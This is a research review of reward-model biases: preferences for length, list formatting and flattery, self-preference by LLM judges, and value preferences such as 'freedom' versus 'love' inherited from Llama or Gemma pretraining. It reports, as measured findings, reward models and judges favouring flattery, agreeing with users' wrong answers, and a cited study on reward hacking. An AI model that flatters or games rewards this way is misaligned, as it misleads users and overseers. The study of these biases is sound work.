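Post-training shapes a language model's style as well as its skills. Two assistants built on the same pretrained network can answer the same question at very different lengths, one in bullet points and the other in paragraphs, and one of them may open by complimenting the user. A reward model that starts from a chat checkpoint inherits the weights that produce this style, and it may then score answers with that assistant's length, formatting, tone or phrasing higher than the preference data alone would teach it to.

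### Two sources of a taste for style

Preference data can teach a taste for style from any starting checkpoint. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, which many open reward models train on. In pairs where only one answer used list formatting, the chosen answer was the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Suppose formatting were the only thing a reward model could detect. The Bradley-Terry loss would then be lowest when the model gave the list a 65.5% chance of winning, which is a score advantage of

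$$\log\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64.$$

For technical jargon, which appeared in the chosen answer 54.4% of the time, the advantage would be about 0.18.

When two answers are otherwise equal, even a small preference for one feature decides which the reward model picks. A model that adds 0.64 for a list will pick the list every time, although it predicts that people would do so only 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write pairs that differed mainly in one feature, and report that models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1%. Training on data like the Skywork pairs could produce the 89.5% figure from any starting checkpoint, so a strong preference for lists is not evidence that the checkpoint contributed to it.

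The starting checkpoint has a less direct influence, because the reward head is new and has no initial preference for the checkpoint's own style. But if post-training has made lists and prose easy to tell apart in the hidden states, the same data may lead the head to give formatting more weight. Post-training also teaches the model to write answers that people like, so it may have brought the features of a good answer close to those of the assistant's typical answer. A head that learns to reward good answers would then partly learn to reward answers typical of the assistant. Both mechanisms are conjectures, and both depend on the checkpoint and the data together.

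A researcher could measure the checkpoint's effect on style preferences by training reward models from the base, SFT and chat checkpoints of one family on identical preference pairs, then comparing how often each picks the longer, more formatted or more flattering of two otherwise equal answers. The researcher could measure the data's effect by keeping one checkpoint and changing the pairs, for example by balancing how often lists appear in chosen and rejected answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses a design similar to the first to study values rather than style, varying the model family while keeping the source and amount of data the same.

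Many style features are easy to count. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

### Reward models and answers from their own lineage

Malik and colleagues ran the closest published test of whether reward models give higher scores to answers from the assistants they started from. They had eight language models answer 977 chat prompts, then scored all the answers with their reward models, which started from Tülu, Llama or Qwen checkpoints. Scores from different reward models aren't comparable, so the team ranked the answers to each prompt by score and averaged each language model's ranks over all prompts.

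They then compared how reward models from different lineages ranked the same assistant's answers. This comparison works even though some of the eight assistants write better answers than others. Suppose that Tülu-started reward models place Tülu's answers 3.2nd on average and Llama-started ones place them 3.8th. Better answers from Tülu would improve both figures, but the gap of 0.6 would still need an explanation. If $R_g(m)$ is the average place that reward models from lineage $g$ give to answers from assistant $m$, a reward model favors its own lineage when

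$$R_{\text{other}}(m) - R_{\text{own}}(m) > 0.$$

Malik and colleagues found that, for all three lineages, each group of reward models ranked answers from its own lineage higher than the other groups did. They call the preference slight but statistically significant.

A difference in accuracy could produce part of such a gap, but it can't easily explain all three results. If Tülu's answers were poor, a more accurate reward model would rank them lower, whatever checkpoint it started from. But if the groups differed only in accuracy, the most accurate group would rank strong assistants higher than the other groups do, the least accurate would rank weak assistants higher, and the middle group would never rank any assistant highest of the three.

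The preference also held when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. However, reward models trained on the Tülu pairs ranked Tülu's answers higher than models trained on the Skywork pairs did, which is unsurprising because the Tülu pairs include answers from the Tülu SFT checkpoint.

Comparing Tülu with Llama Instruct tells us the most about post-training. Both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base, so if reward models initialized from them and trained on the same pairs rank the same answers differently, the difference must come from what the Allen Institute and Meta did after pretraining. The comparison with Qwen mixes the effects of pretraining and post-training.

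The test did not compare base starts with chat starts, so it doesn't show whether a reward model started from the Llama base would favor Tülu's answers, Llama Instruct's answers or neither. Malik and colleagues already trained reward models from the Llama and Qwen bases to compare training stages, so filling this gap would only require scoring the same answers with those models. If post-training causes the preference, a reward model started from the Llama base should rank Tülu's answers lower than models started from Tülu do, and Llama Instruct's answers lower than models started from Llama Instruct do.

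The test also does not identify which features the reward models favor. Assistants' answers differ in length, formatting and choice of content, and a ranking of whole answers reflects all of these at once.

The finding influenced RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues drew the answers for most domains from a wide range of models, because a test made only of Llama answers might favor or disadvantage reward models that started from Llama.

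### Language models that judge their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had already documented the same tendency in chat models that act as judges without any reward training. The researchers had Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. They asked every question twice, with the summaries in the opposite order the second time, because the order often affected the choice. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed.

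For any two of these judges, take each one's average confidence that its own summary was better than the other's. The two averages added up to more than 1. They would have added up to exactly 1 if the judges had agreed about which summaries were better, so at least one judge in each pair favoured its own text. As in the test of reward models, disagreement between judges shows the bias without any measure of true quality.

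Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favor their own text because they recognize it. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Across the original and fine-tuned models, self-preference rose linearly with a model's ability to recognize its own summaries. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or vowel count of two summaries, followed the same linear trend. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

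There are reasons to expect a weaker effect in reward models. A reward model scores one answer at a time, and when rating summaries one at a time, Llama 2 gave similar ratings to all the sources, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed signs of self-preference. Llama 2 7B Chat is also the judge closest in size to the reward models that Malik and colleagues tested.

Reward training could work in the other direction. The two answers in a training pair often come from different models, and if certain models wrote most of the chosen answers, the reward model can lower its loss by learning to recognize them. It might then favor those models, which may not include its own starting checkpoint. The summary experiment also has no comparison with base models, because all three judges were finished assistants.

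### A test based on likelihood

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several biases. Their choice of models helps to separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from that of the data. Three came from applying the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. Malik and colleagues trained the fourth from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The fifth, from the Open Assistant project, started from DeBERTa, an older and smaller network that Microsoft pretrained to analyze text and that had no training as an assistant.

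One of their tests asks whether rewards rise when an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, they computed how probable the answer is under a language model $m$, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for nine other language models:

$$\Delta s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m} \frac{\log P_k(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

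A high value means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. Subtracting the median corrects for bland answers, which are probable under every model. Fein and colleagues correlated this value with the reward over 4,800 answers from 24 language models. The table gives the rank correlations for four of the ten language models, with margins of error of about 0.02 to 0.03.

| Reward model | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct style | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct style | Qwen3 8B style | Qwen3 0.6B style |
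|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-V2 from Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-V2 from Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| AllenAI from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Open Assistant from DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

All five reward models most favour the style of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, though none of them started from it. The five include a DeBERTa reward model, so the preference can't depend on starting from a chat checkpoint. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the style of the language models that wrote or labelled their preference data. The preference may also reflect answer quality, since subtracting the median doesn't remove every difference in quality and better answers may happen to resemble Qwen 2.5's writing.

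When the training data is the same, there is almost no sign that reward models favor the style of their own parent model. The Skywork reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have nearly equal correlations with the Llama style (0.19 and 0.17) and with the Qwen3 8B style (0.08 and 0.06). The one from Qwen3 0.6B has a lower correlation with its own parent's style than any other reward model in the table.

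This seems to conflict with Malik and colleagues' result, but two differences could explain the discrepancy. The Skywork-V2 models trained on about 26 million preference pairs, while Malik and colleagues used at most 350,000, and the extra training may have erased a slight inherited preference. Malik and colleagues also ranked answers that the assistants had written, while the likelihood test scores how typical any answer is of a model, even if a model outside the lineage wrote it. A reward model could favor its parent's own answers for their content without favoring every answer that sounds like its parent.

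### Length, hedging and flattery with the data held fixed

Fein and colleagues also measured specific biases in the same five reward models. To test for length bias, they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of grade-school math questions. Both kinds of answer averaged under 200 words. The same model then rewrote the correct answers to average 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

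The hedging test compares plain correct answers with ones that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In the agreement test, the user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model would otherwise get right, and the test measures how often the model scores the user's answer highest.

| Reward model | Accuracy change, long correct answer | Accuracy change, hedged correct answer | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
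|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 from Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 30.8% |
| Skywork-V2 from Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 23.7% |
| Skywork-V2 from Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43.1% |
| AllenAI from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58.3% |
| Open Assistant from DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63.3% |

The two 8B Skywork reward models share a pipeline but start from different families, and they differ by 6 points on length, 4 on hedging and 7 on agreement. The Skywork and AllenAI reward models descended from Llama 3.1 8B differ by 17.5 points on length and 27.5 on agreement. For length and agreement, changing the data and training procedure mattered far more than changing the family of the starting checkpoint. The comparison is imperfect because the AllenAI model started from the Instruct version, and it is unclear from the Skywork model's name which version it used.

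Four of the five reward models penalized long answers, the opposite of the length bias most people expect. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated the data to remove a preference for length. The DeBERTa model does have the expected bias: it was right 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was long, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it was short. A reward model can therefore develop a strong preference for long answers without starting from a chat checkpoint, although DeBERTa differs from the other four in so many ways that this result is only weak evidence of how a Llama base would behave.

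Model size seems to matter too. On RewardBench 2 answers, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.27 for the Skywork model from Llama 3.1 8B, 0.30 for the one from Qwen3 8B and 0.47 for the one from Qwen3 0.6B. Longer answers are often better, so some correlation is legitimate. But the smallest model relies on length the most and is also the least accurate of the three on that benchmark.

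Bharadwaj and colleagues also used the same data for four reward models, built from Gemma 2 2B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their headline results average the four, which hides any effect of the starting checkpoint, but they also tested three finished assistants as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges picked the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The reward models' preference for flattery was close to people's.

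Finished assistants can strongly favor flattery, while reward models trained on preference data do not always do so. This doesn't establish that reward training removes the preference, because the assistants and the reward models come from different families.

### Base starts against chat starts

No published study appears to have tested length, formatting or flattery bias in reward models that differ only in whether they started from a base, SFT or chat checkpoint. The closest evidence is accuracy on questions designed to catch these biases.

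*RewardBench* keeps its correct answers about as long as the incorrect ones, or shorter, so a reward model that simply prefers length gains nothing and may lose points. In Ahrabian and colleagues' regression runs, the Llama reward model started from a base checkpoint did far worse on hard chat, where the wrong answers are attractive, than any started from a post-trained checkpoint. If post-training gave reward models a strong preference for polish, the base start should have done better there.

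Training after SFT may still do some harm. In the Bradley-Terry runs, the reward model started from the Tülu DPO checkpoint scored higher than the one started from the SFT checkpoint on ordinary chat but lower on hard chat, as one would expect if DPO had strengthened a preference for attractive answers. The hard chat gap is more than three times its standard error, but a single pair of such unstable runs could differ for other reasons.

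Accuracy is an imperfect measure of style bias because a reward model can choose a wrong answer either because it likes the formatting or because it doesn't notice the mistake. *RM-Bench* (2024) separates these causes better by varying the style of the answers. It tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat random guessing when style worked against the correct answer. Models trained with DPO did better on the benchmark than reward models with a reward head.

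This second result bears on the starting checkpoint because a DPO model is a chat checkpoint that has had no reward training. If post-training were the main source of style bias, one would expect such models to do worse. But a DPO model's score includes a correction that a reward head lacks. The score compares the model's probabilities with those of its reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint from which DPO began, so any phrasing equally probable under both cancels out and only the changes made by DPO remain. When Lambert, Pyatkin and their colleagues used a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing, evidently because differences between the two models' probabilities swamped the preferences that DPO taught. Likelihoods contain a lot of information about a model's habits, and a reward head has to learn from the preference data which of those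 habits to ignore.

### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to start from a different checkpoint, such as the SFT version or a chat model from another lineage. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces style bias. The remedies with published results keep the same starting checkpoint and change the data, the loss or the finished reward model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on added pairs in which the wordier, more formatted or more flattering version was the rejected answer. The models then disagreed with the majority of human judges on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the biased version fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

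*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the reward loss that discourages the score from depending on spurious features such as length. Its reward model and policy both start from the same SFT checkpoint of Llama 3 8B. The resulting models did better than ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a separate length penalty. All of them started from the same checkpoint, so the improvement came from the loss. However, the SFT step trained on the chosen answers from the preference data, so the checkpoint had already learned their style before reward training began.

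Fein and colleagues corrected finished reward models. They took the average hidden state of the long correct answers, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from the hidden state $h$ before the reward head read it:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With a linear head $w$, this is the same as editing the head, because $w \cdot h' = (w - (w \cdot p)\,p) \cdot h$. The correction therefore needs no new training and works whether the bias came from the starting checkpoint or from the data. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise changes only the reward head's weights in five public reward models.

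Removing the wordiness direction raised accuracy on long correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for the Skywork model trained from Qwen3 8B. Accuracy on short answers barely changed. The Skywork model trained from Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest bias to begin with and gained only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

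A developer could apply the same projection from the first step of reward training, so that the head never learns to use the direction. This is untested, and the lower layers might learn to encode length along some other direction.

The projection didn't work for agreement with the user. On multiple-choice math questions, it raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it cut agreement with correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the hidden states don't separate harmful agreement from useful agreement along any single direction.

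## Value preferences carried over from pretraining

Starting from a base checkpoint can keep an assistant's habits out of a reward model, but the model still inherits preferences from pretraining. These arise because some ideas appear more often and more favorably than others in the training text, which each company chooses for itself. Reward training corrects these preferences only where the preference pairs are relevant to them. Few pairs involve a choice between freedom and love, for example, so a reward model's scores for answers about which matters more may depend heavily on the network it started from.

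### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined these preferences directly. They gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed each model's score for every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six descended from Llama 3, with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and four from Google's Gemma 2, with 256,000.

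Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer, who trained them on the same preference data. The one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and also scored "wonder" and "hope" highly. The one built from Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

To check whether this pattern was general, the team compared the token rankings of every pair of reward models. They tested whether the rankings were more alike when two models shared a family or developer, or were close in size or leaderboard rank. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 follow-up by much the same team, reports that sharing a family alone explains about 27% of the variance in ranking similarity.

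In a regression with all four factors, however, leaderboard position explained most of the similarity, and shared family added little (a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for position). These factors are hard to separate with ten models. For example, three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion weights and held places 2, 3 and 5, so they share a family and size as well as similar positions.

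Some preferences could come from pretraining, whatever the model family. Most of the ten models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, even though a word's frequency has no bearing on whether it is a good answer. After accounting for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in eight for "the worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect of word frequency carries over from the pretrained model.

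Other preferences probably come from the preference data. Both reward models from the shared developer gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, even as answers to a positive question. Christian and colleagues think these words appear mostly in unsafe, rejected answers in the training pairs. A developer who switched to a base checkpoint but kept the same pairs would probably still have this problem.

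### Agency and communion

The 2026 follow-up compared two concepts from psychology, agency and communion, instead of individual words. Agency covers individual goals and achievement, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists have compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each.

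For this test, the team used the same ten reward models but scored only 263 of these words instead of the whole vocabulary, to keep the computation manageable. They used 54 versions of the prompt, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst, with different wordings such as "of all time" and "in the world".

On the positive prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The effect size (the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is consistent, but the two families overlap a lot.

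The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The Llama models ranked communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing ever", and the Gemma models ranked agency words higher. This suggests that the reward models weren't just giving high scores to familiar words whatever the question. A Llama model that did this with "freedom" would rank it higher for both kinds of prompt.

The preference is relative, since both the Gemma and Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens in the full vocabulary. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

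The team also used a dictionary of words for five moral concerns: authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity. On positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models ranked words for the other three higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst thing. Those three differences may reflect how familiar each family is with the words, so the results for agency, communion and care are better evidence of a difference in values.

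These results don't show which family is closer to human values. The 2025 study compared the ten reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things and concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a model and the volunteers, and 0.55 between one model and another. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, for example, while the models placed it about 320th on average. The volunteers aren't a representative sample, but the reward models seem to share some preferences that the volunteers don't.

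### The same split in the language models

If the reward models inherited their preferences, the language models they came from should have them too. The team ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by how probable Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B each made them as answers to the 54 prompts. Both the base and chat checkpoints showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts.

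The statistical test for this pattern gave an F value of 58.3 for the chat checkpoints and 43.2 for the base ones, where a value near 1 would mean no effect. The difference between the two families therefore existed before post-training, which may have increased it slightly. This evidence comes from one pair of small models, made by companies whose pretraining differs in many ways, so it can't show what in the pretraining caused the difference.

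Post-training does change which answers a model ranks highest when asked for the greatest thing. In the 2025 study, the Gemma base checkpoints gave "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" some of the highest probabilities, but none of these ranked highly in the Gemma chat checkpoints or the reward models. A reward model started from a base checkpoint might therefore begin with some odd preferences that SFT would have removed, as well as those that base and chat checkpoints share.

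### The reward implied by two language models

The follow-up also treats the difference between two language models as if it were a reward model. The idea comes from the objective that PPO maximizes. For one prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the starting policy gives to answer $y$, $q(y)$ the probability under the trained policy, $r(y)$ the reward and $1/\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. PPO then tries to maximize

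$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to $q(y)$ must therefore be the same constant, $\lambda$, for every answer:

$$r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + 1\right) = \lambda.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + c,$$

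where $c$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. (The published version multiplies by $\beta$ instead of dividing by it, which changes the scale but not the ranking.) DPO scores answers with the same log-ratio.

This equation can also be solved for the reward. Given any two language models that assign some probability to every answer, the log-ratio of their probabilities shows which answers training would have to reward to turn the first model into the second. This log-ratio is called the implicit reward, and it can be computed even for models such as Gemma and Llama, where neither was trained from the other.

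In practice, the raw ratio is nearly useless because of very unlikely tokens. The table uses invented probabilities for two models, A and B. The last column is the team's remedy, which multiplies the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p).$$

| Answer | Probability in A | Probability in B | Raw log-ratio | Mixture-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
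| joy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| a stray piece of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.0000001 | 11.51 | 0.0000006 |

By the raw ratio, the models differ most on the piece of code, which B would write once in ten million answers and A almost never. Most of the roughly 85,500 tokens that the two vocabularies share are this unlikely as an answer to the prompt. Pretraining does little to make such tiny probabilities precise, so a ranking by the raw ratio is mostly noise. With the weighting, "freedom" comes first and "love" last, and the code has practically no effect.

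To test the weighted score, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "tradition" and "obedience", and compared it with the original model. Those ten words received the ten highest scores. Several other formulas did equally well, but the team preferred this one partly because swapping the two models only flips the sign of every score.

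They then computed the reward that would turn the Gemma 2 2B chat checkpoint into the Llama 3.2 3B one. "Freedom" scored highest in the whole shared vocabulary, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a marker for bold text. This is stronger evidence than the dictionary test because nobody chose the words in advance.

The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model (2 to 27 billion weights) with a Llama 3 chat model (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size, so a developer can't count on a larger checkpoint to have a weaker preference. The 21 pairings included only chat checkpoints and used only the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

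### How much preference data removes the difference

The ten public reward models differ in size, data and training method, so the team also trained their own. They started from the chat checkpoints of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both for two epochs with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same preference pairs and settings. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork data, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and scored every token in its vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

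In the Skywork runs, training on the same pairs made the Llama and Gemma reward models more alike. The gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint and stopped narrowing after the fourth, well before training ended. Throughout training, the Llama model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma model did. Between the first and last checkpoints, the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy".

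Training on more preference pairs narrowed the final gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the pairs mattered little. The team estimates that overcoming the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more. Many reward models train on fewer, including Wang and colleagues' much larger ones.

The figure of 100,000 doesn't hold in general. The team also trained a reward model from a small Qwen 2.5 chat checkpoint, and it favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap between the Qwen and Llama models didn't narrow, and may have widened, over training on 106,000 Skywork pairs.

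The training method may also matter. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Full fine-tuning can change the network more and might remove an inherited preference with fewer training pairs, but nobody has compared the two methods for this purpose.

Two of the ten public reward models give a reason to expect the opposite from some methods. They trained on more than 630,000 pairs and still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma. Their developers had used a method from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which aims to protect what the starting checkpoint has learned. Yang and colleagues were concerned that a new, random reward head distorts the network's hidden states early in training, so that the reward model does worse on unfamiliar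 kinds of text. They therefore keep the old output layer next to the reward head and train both at once:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, and $\alpha$ weights the text loss $L_{\text{text}}$. In the version that worked most reliably, $L_{\text{text}}$ falls as the model makes the chosen answers more probable, so the hidden states must stay useful for generating text.

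With a Gemma chat checkpoint and 400,000 training pairs, adding a loss that keeps the hidden states usable for writing text raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that was unlike the training data. But these hidden states may also keep more of the original model's preferences. If so, a developer would have to choose between better accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and less inherited bias. This hypothesis is untested because nobody trained the same models on 630,000 pairs without the extra loss.

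Language models trained on preferences show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chat checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, with both DPO and PPO. They gave the models short stories, such as one in which someone has to tell a friend what they thought of a cake, and used the replies to estimate how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

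Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, made both models more informative than Anthropic's data did. But the Qwen model was more informative than the Llama one with either dataset, and in most respects the two didn't converge. Murthy and colleagues studied policies rather than reward models, and trained for only one epoch.

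### Evidence on base checkpoints

Every training run began from a chat checkpoint, so the runs don't show whether a reward model started from a base checkpoint would be more neutral. To test this, the team could train reward models from the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same pairs, then compare the gap between families at each stage. The token probabilities suggest that the gap would also appear with base checkpoints, but they don't establish this, because a reward model's scores don't come from those probabilities.

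The one-word format is another limitation. Real answers are much longer, and a reward model that prefers the word "freedom" to the word "love" may not prefer an essay on freedom to an essay on love. The 2025 study used a search algorithm to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and words like "love" came up again. But its searches for two- and three-token answers used only the small Gemma reward model, so they don't test whether the difference between Gemma and Llama extends to longer text.

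Research on cognitive biases in language models suggests another reason to doubt that a base checkpoint is neutral. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 of these biases, such as preferring a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two models with public training data, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

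Before any fine-tuning, both models looked almost unbiased on three of the tests. On a test of the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, scored from −1 to 1, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that later training brings out. A base checkpoint could therefore look neutral when tested and still become biased in its own way during reward training. However, the experiments used language models, not reward models, and OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so effects attributed to pretraining may not come only from the text each model read.

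The direct evidence about reward models started from base checkpoints concerns random variation rather than values. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained T5 models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, the team then trained five reward models from every pretrained model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 at each size.

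On held-out data like their training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 new outputs, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. In another test, one reward model picked the best of several answers and others scored its choice. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first gave the choice higher scores than those from a different run did, and the gap didn't disappear at larger sizes.

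The preference pairs don't determine a reward model's scores on text unlike them. Reward models with the same architecture, pretraining recipe and preference data still scored such text differently when their base models were pretrained with different seeds. A developer who compares reward models started from different base checkpoints should expect some differences of this kind. The difference between Llama and Gemma is more systematic, because it appears in the same direction across several sizes and releases.

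Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the random part by averaging the scores of several reward models. To make scores from different models comparable, they added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. They then used reward models with 3 billion weights to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model to judge how often the pick beat the original policy's summary. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an average of five from one pretraining run, and 90% with an average of five from different pretraining runs.

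Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. All five pretraining runs used the same collection of web text, so a value preference that comes from the text would probably appear in all five and remain after averaging. Five reward models descended from Llama would likewise share its preference for agency. A developer could instead average reward models from Llama and Gemma, whose preferences partly offset each other, but there is no published test of whether this gives a more balanced reward.

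## Effect on the policy trained against the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model to train a policy, so the most useful thing to know about a starting checkpoint is how good a policy it leads to. Benchmark accuracy is much easier to measure, and the comparisons of training stages all rely on it. When Malik and colleagues tested whether the two measures agree, the reward models with the best benchmark scores, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, led to some of the weakest policies.

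### One policy and 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against each of 17 of their reward models. The training prompts came from the Tülu preference data, and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy had a weight of 0.05. They tested each trained policy on nine tasks from the Tülu evaluation suite and reported the average for its best checkpoint. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training and, for comparison, Tülu 3 8B DPO averaged 60.3.

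They also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. Tülu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests, and each reward model picked one. The tests differ from those used for PPO, so scores in the last two columns of this table can be compared within each column but not between them.

| Starting checkpoint | Reward data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
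|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.6 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 1 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tülu 3 final | Tülu and Skywork | 2 | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–59.9 | 51.7–52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 1 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 | 55.7–56.4 |
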